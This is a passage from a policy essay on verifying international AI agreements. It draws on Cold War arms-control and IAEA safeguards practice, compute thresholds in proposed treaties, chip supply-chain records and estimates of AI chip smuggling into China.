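A government that expects a decisive advantage from AI is about as strongly tempted as a violator can be, so Lazear's argument seems to favour announced monitoring. That argument rests on a model of speeding in which each mile counts separately, so 10 safe miles are worth having even if drivers speed on the other 90. But a single successful AI project may be enough to defeat an agreement, and a violator who knows which sites the monitors are watching will choose another.

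Announced monitoring therefore makes most sense where a project cannot avoid it. Monitors could openly station inspectors at the few factories that make the most advanced chips, because a violator needs those chips wherever it plans to use them. Random visits suit warehouses and small data centres, which are too numerous to watch continuously. If resources are very thin, monitors might publish a shorter list of site types that they will visit at random, often enough to deter, and neglect the others. This fails if a violator can make do with the neglected sites.

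### The monitor's dilemma over disclosure

Monitors also have to decide how much to reveal about their methods. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), an essay on secret military capabilities, describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviet Union would respond by making its submarines quieter. The tracking could hardly deter Moscow while Moscow did not know about it. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviet Union did take countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

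Each way out of this dilemma has a drawback. Saying nothing about the method protects it but does nothing to deter. Claiming to have it without offering proof may not be believed. A demonstration convinces the other side but also helps it work out what to hide. Deterrence may then last only until the other side adapts, unless adapting is so expensive that the project no longer seems worthwhile.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) concludes that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. Washington kept it secret because it was valuable and apparently easy to counter. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released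 intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it slow and costly to change their communications.

By these tests, an AI monitor should conceal an informant inside a suspected project, because the informant would be hard to replace and easy to silence. It can talk openly about infrared satellites, because several countries operate them and a large data centre can evade them only by sending its heat somewhere less visible. A reward for whistleblowers has to be public, because it can only motivate people who know about it.

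Disclosure can also be partial. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, suggests showing what a force can do while hiding the technical details of its equipment. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft worked but fed it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet system that could counter them. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* adds that a rival that only partly understands a capability may spend money defending against the wrong thing. Monitors of AI development could similarly describe a hidden site without revealing how they found it.

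Writing about nuclear intelligence in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to expose other states' violations publicly but hold back for fear of revealing their sources and methods. They suggest that a properly equipped international organisation could analyse the evidence and act on it without publishing it. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence with such organisations is critical to verifying arms control, although it creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the organisation.

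Publicizing violations may do harm even when it puts no intelligence source at risk. Carnegie and Carson find in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken a set of rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. A public accusation might therefore persuade one government that monitors can catch it, but also persuade another that its rivals are already cheating.

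### Learning from tests that go unpunished

A government unsure how good the monitors are can test them with a small violation. It might buy a few hundred chips through a front company, or run a modest undeclared cluster, and wait for a reaction. Chip smugglers can learn the same way from every shipment that gets through.

Suppose its leaders think the monitors are equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong monitors would notice such a test 40 per cent of the time and weak ones 5 per cent, so the leaders put the risk of detection on the first test at 22.5 per cent. Every test that brings no reaction makes weak monitoring look more likely. How fast their estimate of the risk falls depends on whether monitors react to everything they find.

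| Tests without a reaction | Believed chance of detection if monitors always react | Believed chance if they react to half of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 19% | 21% |
| 3 | 12% | 17% |
| 5 | 8% | 14% |

A state that would violate only if it thought the risk of being caught was below 15 per cent is deterred at first. If monitors always react to what they detect, three tests that draw no reaction lower its estimate of the risk enough for it to violate. It puts its chance of getting through all three tests without a reaction at 54 per cent. If monitors often keep their findings to themselves, the state is still deterred after the same three tests, because the monitors may have detected them and said nothing.

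That silence helps only if the violator expects a penalty eventually, because a monitor that never acts on what it finds deters no better than one that finds nothing. Monitors can also slow the decay by changing their methods, which makes past success a weaker guide to future risk. The tests may also mislead the violator, since a few hundred chips draw little power and need few staff. A government that has hidden a small cluster three times knows little about its chances of hiding one a hundred times larger, though it may think otherwise.

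### Leaders who misjudge the risk

Leaders who underestimate their chance of being caught are harder to deter. If a 30 per cent chance of detection would deter them, but they believe the chance is half what it really is, the real chance has to reach 60 per cent. If their threshold is 50 per cent, detection has to be certain. When several governments are considering a secret project, the one that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to try, so monitoring that would deter an average government may not be enough.

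Leaders may also get bad information from their own officials, because those who run a project have an incentive to assure their superiors that it is well hidden. Secrecy makes this harder to correct, because the counterintelligence officers who best understand foreign surveillance may not know the project exists. Green and Long describe a similar problem in Washington, where very few people fully know both American and rival secret capabilities. American diplomats may therefore not know what their country can detect, and so cannot hint at it in negotiations.

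Iraq shows how little control leaders can have over what outsiders learn. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) studies how the regime decided what to reveal about its banned weapons between 1991 and 2003, when neither disclosure nor denial seemed likely to end sanctions. The problem was harder because subordinates did not reliably do what the leaders wanted. Leaders in that position could overestimate or underestimate their risk of being caught, because they might not know what their own staff had hidden or let slip.

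Monitors can sometimes bypass those subordinates and speak directly to the head of government. An envoy who privately shows the leader a photograph of an unfinished building and explains its purpose may do more to change the leader's estimate of the chance of being caught than years of published reports. The leader will then order a search for the leak, so the monitors have to decide whether stopping this project is worth losing a source that might have revealed the next one.

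## How much verification is enough

No treaty lets its signatories be certain that everyone is complying, so governments have to decide which violations they can risk missing. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, American officials considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. A violation counted as militarily significant if it might undermine the security of the other signatories (Woolf 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*).

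Negotiators also chose what to limit based partly on what monitors could observe. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), this is part of the reason the first SALT agreement capped missile launchers instead of missiles or warheads. Similarly, proposed AI agreements cap training compute because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can measure what a secret model can do.

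### From adequate to effective verification

By the 1980s, American critics thought this standard was too lax. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the treaties had not deterred Soviet violations, and that these were often militarily significant. Its examples were a new long-range missile and a missile-tracking radar. Woolf writes that the Reagan administration also wanted to detect breaches with no military importance, because the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed free to break treaties at will. The administration called its new standard "effective verification".

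In practice the two standards were very similar. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Paul Nitze, who had led the American team negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, as saying that effective verification meant detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". In a speech of December 1987, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide some of the missiles that the treaty banned. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But Nitze argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without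 being noticed. Without those activities, a few hidden missiles would not be a significant military capability.

A secret AI project gives monitors fewer of these later chances. Its developers can test a model in the building where they trained it, then copy it elsewhere. Monitors might notice the many more chips needed to serve millions of users, but a few hundred copies searching for weaknesses in a rival's software would need far fewer. Monitors therefore have more reason to find an AI project before training ends than American intelligence had to find every stored missile.

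Verification also depends on knowing how much a country had at the start. A newspaper report in the same CIA file describes a Pentagon dispute over whether the Soviet Union had more intermediate-range missiles than the 650 it had declared. American inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy every declared missile without settling that question. An AI agreement would face the same problem with chips that companies bought before anyone kept a register.

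A violation that looks small as a percentage can still be large. SIPRI's 1985 chapter *The politics of verification* discusses a proposed ban on producing nuclear explosive material. The proposal counted monitoring as adequate if it could detect secret production of more than 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. That would have allowed 1 per cent a year to go unnoticed, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, warned that a president who defended such a standard would probably end up on the front page of The New York Times.

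The same difficulty arises with the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would leave about 300,000 unfound. If those all performed like H100s, they could carry out about 10^27 operations in 100 days, around 50 times what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. This is an extreme case, since one state would have to own all the missing chips and link them in secret.

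Whether a hidden project of a given size matters depends on the agreement's purpose. A project with 1 per cent of its rival's compute may change little if the aim is to keep two countries' military power in balance. But if the aim is to stop anyone from building a system that could cause a catastrophe, the project's size relative to its rival's does not matter.

If monitors had to catch every breach, they would have to investigate many more pieces of ambiguous evidence. The SIPRI chapter favors a standard based on military significance, partly because it is less vulnerable to false alarms. The critics were still partly right, because small breaches that go unpunished can encourage larger ones. Monitors could design their system to find significant projects and still respond to any smaller violations they happen to discover.

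### How the IAEA sets its targets

The SIPRI chapter reports that analysts disagreed about how likely detection has to be. Some wanted a 90 per cent chance, to reassure the monitoring side, while others thought 30 per cent would be enough to deter a violator. By the deterrence formula given earlier, 30 per cent is enough if a state would lose at least 2.3 times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. Deterring a state whose gain would be nine times its loss requires a 90 per cent chance. According to the chapter, such calculations probably cannot settle real cases, because nobody can measure the political gains and losses.

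The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has adopted numerical targets. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also sets timeliness goals, the periods within which inspectors aim to detect a diversion.

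| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These periods roughly reflect how long a state would take to turn each material into weapon components. Spent fuel takes one to three months because the state first has to extract the plutonium. Plutonium metal takes only seven to ten days, so inspectors who meet their one-month goal might still be too late. The agency can accept longer periods in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material.

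Inspectors rarely measure every item in a store, so they have to decide how many to check. The IAEA's sampling plans have traditionally aimed for a detection probability of 90, 50 or 20 per cent, depending on the material and the other safeguards in place. The approximate sample size is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)),

where N is the number of items, d is the number a thief would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the chance of missing the theft that the inspectors will accept. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors have to check 88. For 50 per cent they have to check 32, and for 20 per cent only 11.

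The same method could work for chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI. One equivalent is a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that countries give the IAEA. Krawec considers it hard to introduce now because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

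Suppose inspectors had an inventory of a data centre with 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, eight to a server. If a significant quantity were 1,000 chips, a violator would have to remove 125 servers or replace them with dummies, and inspectors would need to check only about 23 servers for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If a significant quantity were 16 chips, the violator would have to remove or replace only two servers, and inspectors would need to check 855 for the same chance.Qualifying a smaller number of chips as significant therefore greatly increases the number of servers inspectors must check.

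Sampling works only on sites that inspectors know about. Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme exposed this weakness in the IAEA's system. Similarly, inspectors could use a chip inventory to identify chips missing from a known data centre, but not to find where they had gone or to detect chips that nobody had declared.

### Compute thresholds in proposed agreements

The nearest equivalent in AI to a significant quantity is a limit on the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen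 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's. The thresholds in existing European and Californian laws fall between the two. The following table shows how large a project each threshold implies, using the same assumptions about chip performance and power as before.

| Training operations | Use | H100s for a 100-day run | Power |
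|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's threshold for approval and monitoring | 3 | 4 kW |
| 10^24 | MIRI's ban | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | Notification under the EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | Coverage by California's frontier AI law | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's proposed cap | 290,000 | 400 MW |

A run that broke Aguirre's cap in 100 days would need one of the world's larger data centres, whereas one that broke MIRI's ban would fit in part of an ordinary commercial building. The smaller run would be harder to detect. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their limit would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Aguirre's cap is much easier to verify, but adopting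 it means assuming that models trained with up to 10^27 operations are safe enough to permit.

The 16-chip limit fits the ban reasonably well. At the same efficiency, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but almost five years to reach 10^24. A violator could try to reach 10^24 in about 100 days by linking 18 of these clusters in different buildings, although slow connections between the sites would make the training less efficient. Each cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring, so inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were linked.

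A timeliness goal for AI would depend on both the threshold and the amount of compute. A known data centre with 100,000 H100s could switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run and pass 10^24 operations in about seven hours. It would take about three days to reach 10^25 and 290 days to reach 10^27. Monthly inspections could catch a run near 10^27 while it was under way, but a run to 10^24 could start and finish between inspections. MIRI's draft accordingly gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first.

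### A threshold that falls over time

The plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics and changes little from year to year, but the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls as researchers find better algorithms and training data. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

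The next table applies those rates to the following three years. It shows how many H100s would be needed to match a training run that now takes 2,900 of them 100 days. It also shows how long 16 H100s would take to match a run of 10^24 operations using today's methods, which would now take them about five years.

| Compute needed halves every | Reduction over three years | H100s for the 100-day run | Time with 16 H100s |
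|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 147-fold | 20 | 12 days |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 130 | 80 days |
| 14 months | 6-fold | 490 | 10 months |

At the middle rate, a cluster small enough to escape MIRI's rules could do in under three months what would take it almost five years now. The estimate predates the latest methods of training models to reason, so the current rate could differ. Some algorithmic improvements also help large projects more than small ones, so a hidden project might benefit less than these figures suggest.

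Negotiators could allow for more efficient training methods by setting the compute limit well below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose they ban training runs above 10^24 operations but believe that danger begins at 10^26. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model halves every eight months, that hundredfold margin lasts about four and a half years, or less than three if it halves every five months.

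*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that they could also lower the limit as methods improve. But each cut would bring more chips and buildings under the rules, including some that their owners had never had to declare. MIRI's draft instead tries to slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, by banning research that would make frontier AI more capable. If the ban doubled the halving time from eight months to 16, the compute needed would fall about fivefold over three years instead of 23-fold. Monitors would then have to look for banned research as well as banned training runs, and a small research group leaves far fewer traces than a data centre.

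Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working an "enforcement breaking point". They compare how well monitors could keep known chips under control, stop new chips from escaping registration and find chips that are already hidden. As the threshold falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Inspectors can still watch each known chip, and new chips still come from a handful of factories. If the threshold fell far enough, a state might be able to make the chips it needed in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

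Verification standards went out of date during the Cold War too. According to a declassified history released by the NRO, the American agency that operates spy satellites, officials judged the monitoring measures in the 1972 and 1974 agreements largely by their experience in the late 1960s. An AI agreement that took as long to negotiate could be out of date before it came into force.

A falling threshold matters less if the main fear is that a rival will gain an advantage. In an open race, a secret project that matches today's best model in three years may be far behind everyone else. But an agreement that stops the leading developers would let the secret project catch up, because their models would stay the same while the cost of matching them kept falling.

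### Why states refuse full surveillance

States usually refuse to let inspectors see everything, even when missing a small project could be disastrous. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they help its rival attack or outcompete it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

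In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. If the two value the future almost as much as the present, monitoring from outside can sustain an agreement when

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k.

λ is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, τ is the chance of detecting work that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the work. W is how much better off the violator would be after succeeding than after being punished. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, and the monitoring state can offer all of it as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward the violator can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

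Suppose λ is 10 per cent, k is 1, W is 60 and S is 10. The violator expects to gain 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5, so the agreement holds if τ is at least 44 per cent. The model assumes that everyone finds out as soon as the secret work succeeds, which is reasonable for a large army but less so for an AI system. If a successful violator could stay hidden and keep receiving the agreement's rewards, τ would have to be about 56 per cent.

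Suppose that watching from outside gives a 20 per cent chance of detection and unrestricted inspections give 70 per cent. The inspections would deter cheating, but if the inspectors also learned how to destroy the inspected state's defences in a surprise attack, that state would be safer without the agreement. A method that gave a 60 per cent chance of detection and revealed nothing else would solve the problem for both sides.

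Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover British military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which governments could count reliably through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

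President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 shows why a state might be right to refuse monitoring. It would have let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory to reduce the fear of surprise attack. According to the SIPRI chapter, the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where those forces were. American flights over Soviet territory could have supplied that information.

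Some disputes over inspection have been insincere. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at the first SALT talks, recalled that President Nixon told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. A government that does not want an AI agreement could similarly insist on inspections it expects its rival to reject.

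### What AI monitoring would expose

Inspectors who know only the total number of chips in a country can estimate roughly how much AI work it could do, but they learn little about where to attack it or what its models can do. A register of each chip's location is more useful to inspectors, but an enemy could also use it to choose which buildings to bomb or sabotage. Baker notes that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

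Power data is more sensitive when it is more detailed. A site's monthly consumption gives only a rough idea of its capacity. Measurements taken many times a second inside the building can help distinguish training from other work, but they may also reveal when a military customer is busy or how a company runs its models.

Inspections inside a data centre provide the strongest evidence but also pose the greatest security risk. An inspector might copy a model worth billions of dollars, see an intelligence agency's data or plant software for later sabotage. Countries are most likely to refuse inspection of the chips their armed forces use, where they might also most easily hide forbidden work. Baker thinks methods of checking chips without revealing their data could reduce these worries to a level that states accepted in nuclear arms control, but engineers would first have to develop those methods.

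Political conditions also affect how much access states will allow. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that agreements become possible when domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, makes a rival's future behaviour uncertain. States that already had informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception choose intensive verification. The United States and China look more like the second group, so they might need the inspections they would find hardest to accept.

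States could accept verification measures in stages. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors before covering all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. An AI agreement could begin with chip totals and power data and add inspections later, but the falling threshold would leave less time to build the system than nuclear inspectors had.

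## Tracking chips and exports

An AI agreement that began with chip totals would depend on records that companies already keep. An advanced chip changes hands several times between the factory and the data centre, and each company that handles it records some information about it, either for its own accounts or to comply with export law. Nobody combines these records into a single register. The smuggling of chips into China shows how well the records work when people try to exploit the gaps between them.

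### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC or a packaging firm then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough for AI work. An assembler such as the American company Super Micro installs the chips in servers, often eight in each, and sells the servers to data-centre operators directly or through distributors.

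| Step | Main records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafer orders, identity of the designer | TSMC |
| Packaging and testing | Working chips, memory stacks used | TSMC, packaging firms, memory makers |
| Sale of the chip | Serial numbers, first buyer | Nvidia |
| Server assembly | Server serial numbers, customer orders | Super Micro and other assemblers |
| Distribution and export | Invoices, customs declarations, licences | Distributors, customs agencies, BIS |
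| Data centre | Installed equipment, customer accounts | The operator |

Records lower in the table are less reliable. TSMC has few customers for its most advanced chips and knows them well, while a distributor in Malaysia may know a buyer only as the name on an order. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip makers count a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be an assembler. Nvidia's accounts therefore don't show where every chip ends up. If a buyer lies about the final destination, the assembler, the shipper and the licensing office may all copy the lie into their files.

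Chips can be accounted for because few companies can do the early steps of production. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could cover these early steps by visiting a handful of sites.

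They could also check one company's figures against another's. Suppose memory makers deliver five million stacks for a chip that uses five. The packaging firm can make at most a million chips from them. If it reports 900,000, it has to account for the other half a million stacks, which might be spoiled, in storage or inside unreported chips.

Under American rules, a chip factory or packaging firm must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule left fewer ways to show this when the United States has not approved the chip's designer. That makes it harder to order AI chips under a false description. Control later in the supply chain depends more on other governments. In 2025, Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment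 of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", in the Malaysian trade minister's words (Fortune, 2025).

### How many chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. These figures appear to be in H100 equivalents (H100e), since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total.

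Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A single owner with a million chips could run a hundred of the 10,000-chip projects described at the start.

Epoch AI could trace so much compute because ownership is concentrated. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The institute works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, not from a count of individual chips. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts divide that revenue among those customers. If the total of 15.7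 million H100e for known owners were only 5 per cent too high, another 785,000 H100e would have no known owner.

The world total is also out of date. It covers sales up to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's processors in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are or who uses them. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of compute, own very little of what they use, so a list of owners would mostly show the cloud companies they rent from.

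### Estimating what reaches China

Smuggling is the best available test of chip tracking because smugglers are really trying to evade monitors who are really trying to find them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

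One way to estimate how many chips have been diverted is to start with known cases. Researchers listed allegations from indictments and press investigations, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of this total. American prosecutors accuse people connected to Super Micro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based firm mentioned earlier, accounts for another 111,000 H100e. Reporters found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the firm's sites.

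The missing 50,000 processors might be in storage or in transit, and Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. Epoch AI's model therefore allows that none of them may have gone to China. It also discounts the other cases because some claims may be false or exaggerated, then raises the total to account for undetected smuggling. The median assumption is that outsiders learn of 25 per cent of diverted compute, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

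The other method starts with the dealers who sell restricted chips inside China. The model assumes that 38 to 150 dealers operated in 2024, each typically selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that users obtained without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. The result is a median of 700,000 chips. Combining the distributions from the two methods gives 660,000.

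The two routes give fairly similar estimates, but some of the same chips and news reports probably contribute to both. The 25 per cent detection rate is also an assumption, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the estimate cannot show how good detection is. The first route would give roughly 1.3 million H100e if outsiders learn of only 10 per cent, and about 170,000 if they learn of 80 per cent.

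Even the median is a lot of compute. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e in 2024, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI could direct its chips to a single purpose, while the smuggled ones are spread among many buyers. One Chinese dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A government that wanted to use the smuggled chips for a secret project would first have to collect them or link them together.

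### The gap in the trade figures

Customs data offer a check that does not depend on indictments or news reports. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. Mirror-trade analysis compares the two records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a difference of $3.2 billion.

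Honest trade can also produce gaps between reported exports and imports. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, and exporting countries usually leave them out. But adding 10 per cent for these would raise Malaysia's figure only to $0.66 billion. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but over two years this should affect only a small part of the total. Trade through third countries could explain more, because the two customs services may record a shipment's origin or destination differently.

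Smuggling fits the pattern well because a smuggler has to deceive officials in Malaysia but has less need to deceive those in China, where selling the chips is legal. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers opened a shipment of "computer parts" in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers containing AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). If the shipment had gone on to China and its buyer had declared it correctly, China would have recorded servers that Malaysia had not.

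The Super Micro case implies a price of about $17,700 per H100e. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Analysts cannot simply add these to the list of known cases, because some of the servers may contain no restricted chips and others may already be on the list.

This method can reveal a smuggling route without access to the companies involved, but it does not identify the company or the building. It is also slow. Epoch AI published its comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the last shipment. A government hiding its own project could also alter its import figures, which traders cannot do.

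### Found, but usually after delivery

Investigators have discovered a lot of chip diversion but stopped little of it. Epoch AI notes that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender can expose shipments made months or years before. A 25 per cent chance of discovery would deter a state that stood to lose more than three times what it could gain, but only if discovery came early enough for others to act.

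The Super Micro case shows how long discovery can take. Prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The Justice Department unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026, according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. At the price given above, those servers amount to about 29,000 H100e, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. If one buyer had installed and linked them all in three months, it could have finished two such runs before the charges became public.

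BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company well before the indictment, so the indictment date overstates how long American officials took to notice a problem. The hold may have kept later servers out of China, but it could not bring back those already there.

Checks before or at delivery can also fail. One broker arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled.

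Public records of individual shipments reveal only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts, often through companies without the usual credentials.

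### Profits and prosecutions

The profits help explain why the trade continues. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. If the only penalty were losing the goods, the smuggler would risk $50 million to gain $53 million, and smuggling would be profitable unless the authorities seized more than 51 per cent of shipments. In another case, goods that cost $180 million sold for $230 million, so seizing 22 per cent would have been enough to eliminate the profit.

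The threat of prison makes chip smuggling less attractive, at least for people American prosecutors can reach. The Super Micro defendants include the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Other cases have ended in plea deals, including one involving Hao Global, a firm that had diverted 1,776 H100s. A dealer in Shenzhen who buys from a middleman faces much less risk of prison.

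Enforcement agencies also lack staff and money. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that it had found the smuggling almost impossible to stop. CyberScoop likewise attributes the smuggling to high profits and too little spending on enforcement. More investigators would probably catch more smugglers, so the present detection rate is a poor guide to what a well-funded agency could achieve.

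### From traders to governments

A state bound by an agreement could be easier or harder to catch than these traders. Dealers have to advertise, which is how reporters found them and how Epoch AI could estimate the size of the market. A state buying chips for itself would not need to advertise, and it could use its intelligence service to set up front companies and protect the people who ran them.

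A large secret project needs many chips under one organiser's control. A dealer who loses one shipment in 20 can still make a good profit from the other 19, but for a state a single discovery might expose the whole project. If each shipment had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, monitors would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20 shipments. The state could use fewer, larger shipments, but these would be harder to explain to a supplier.

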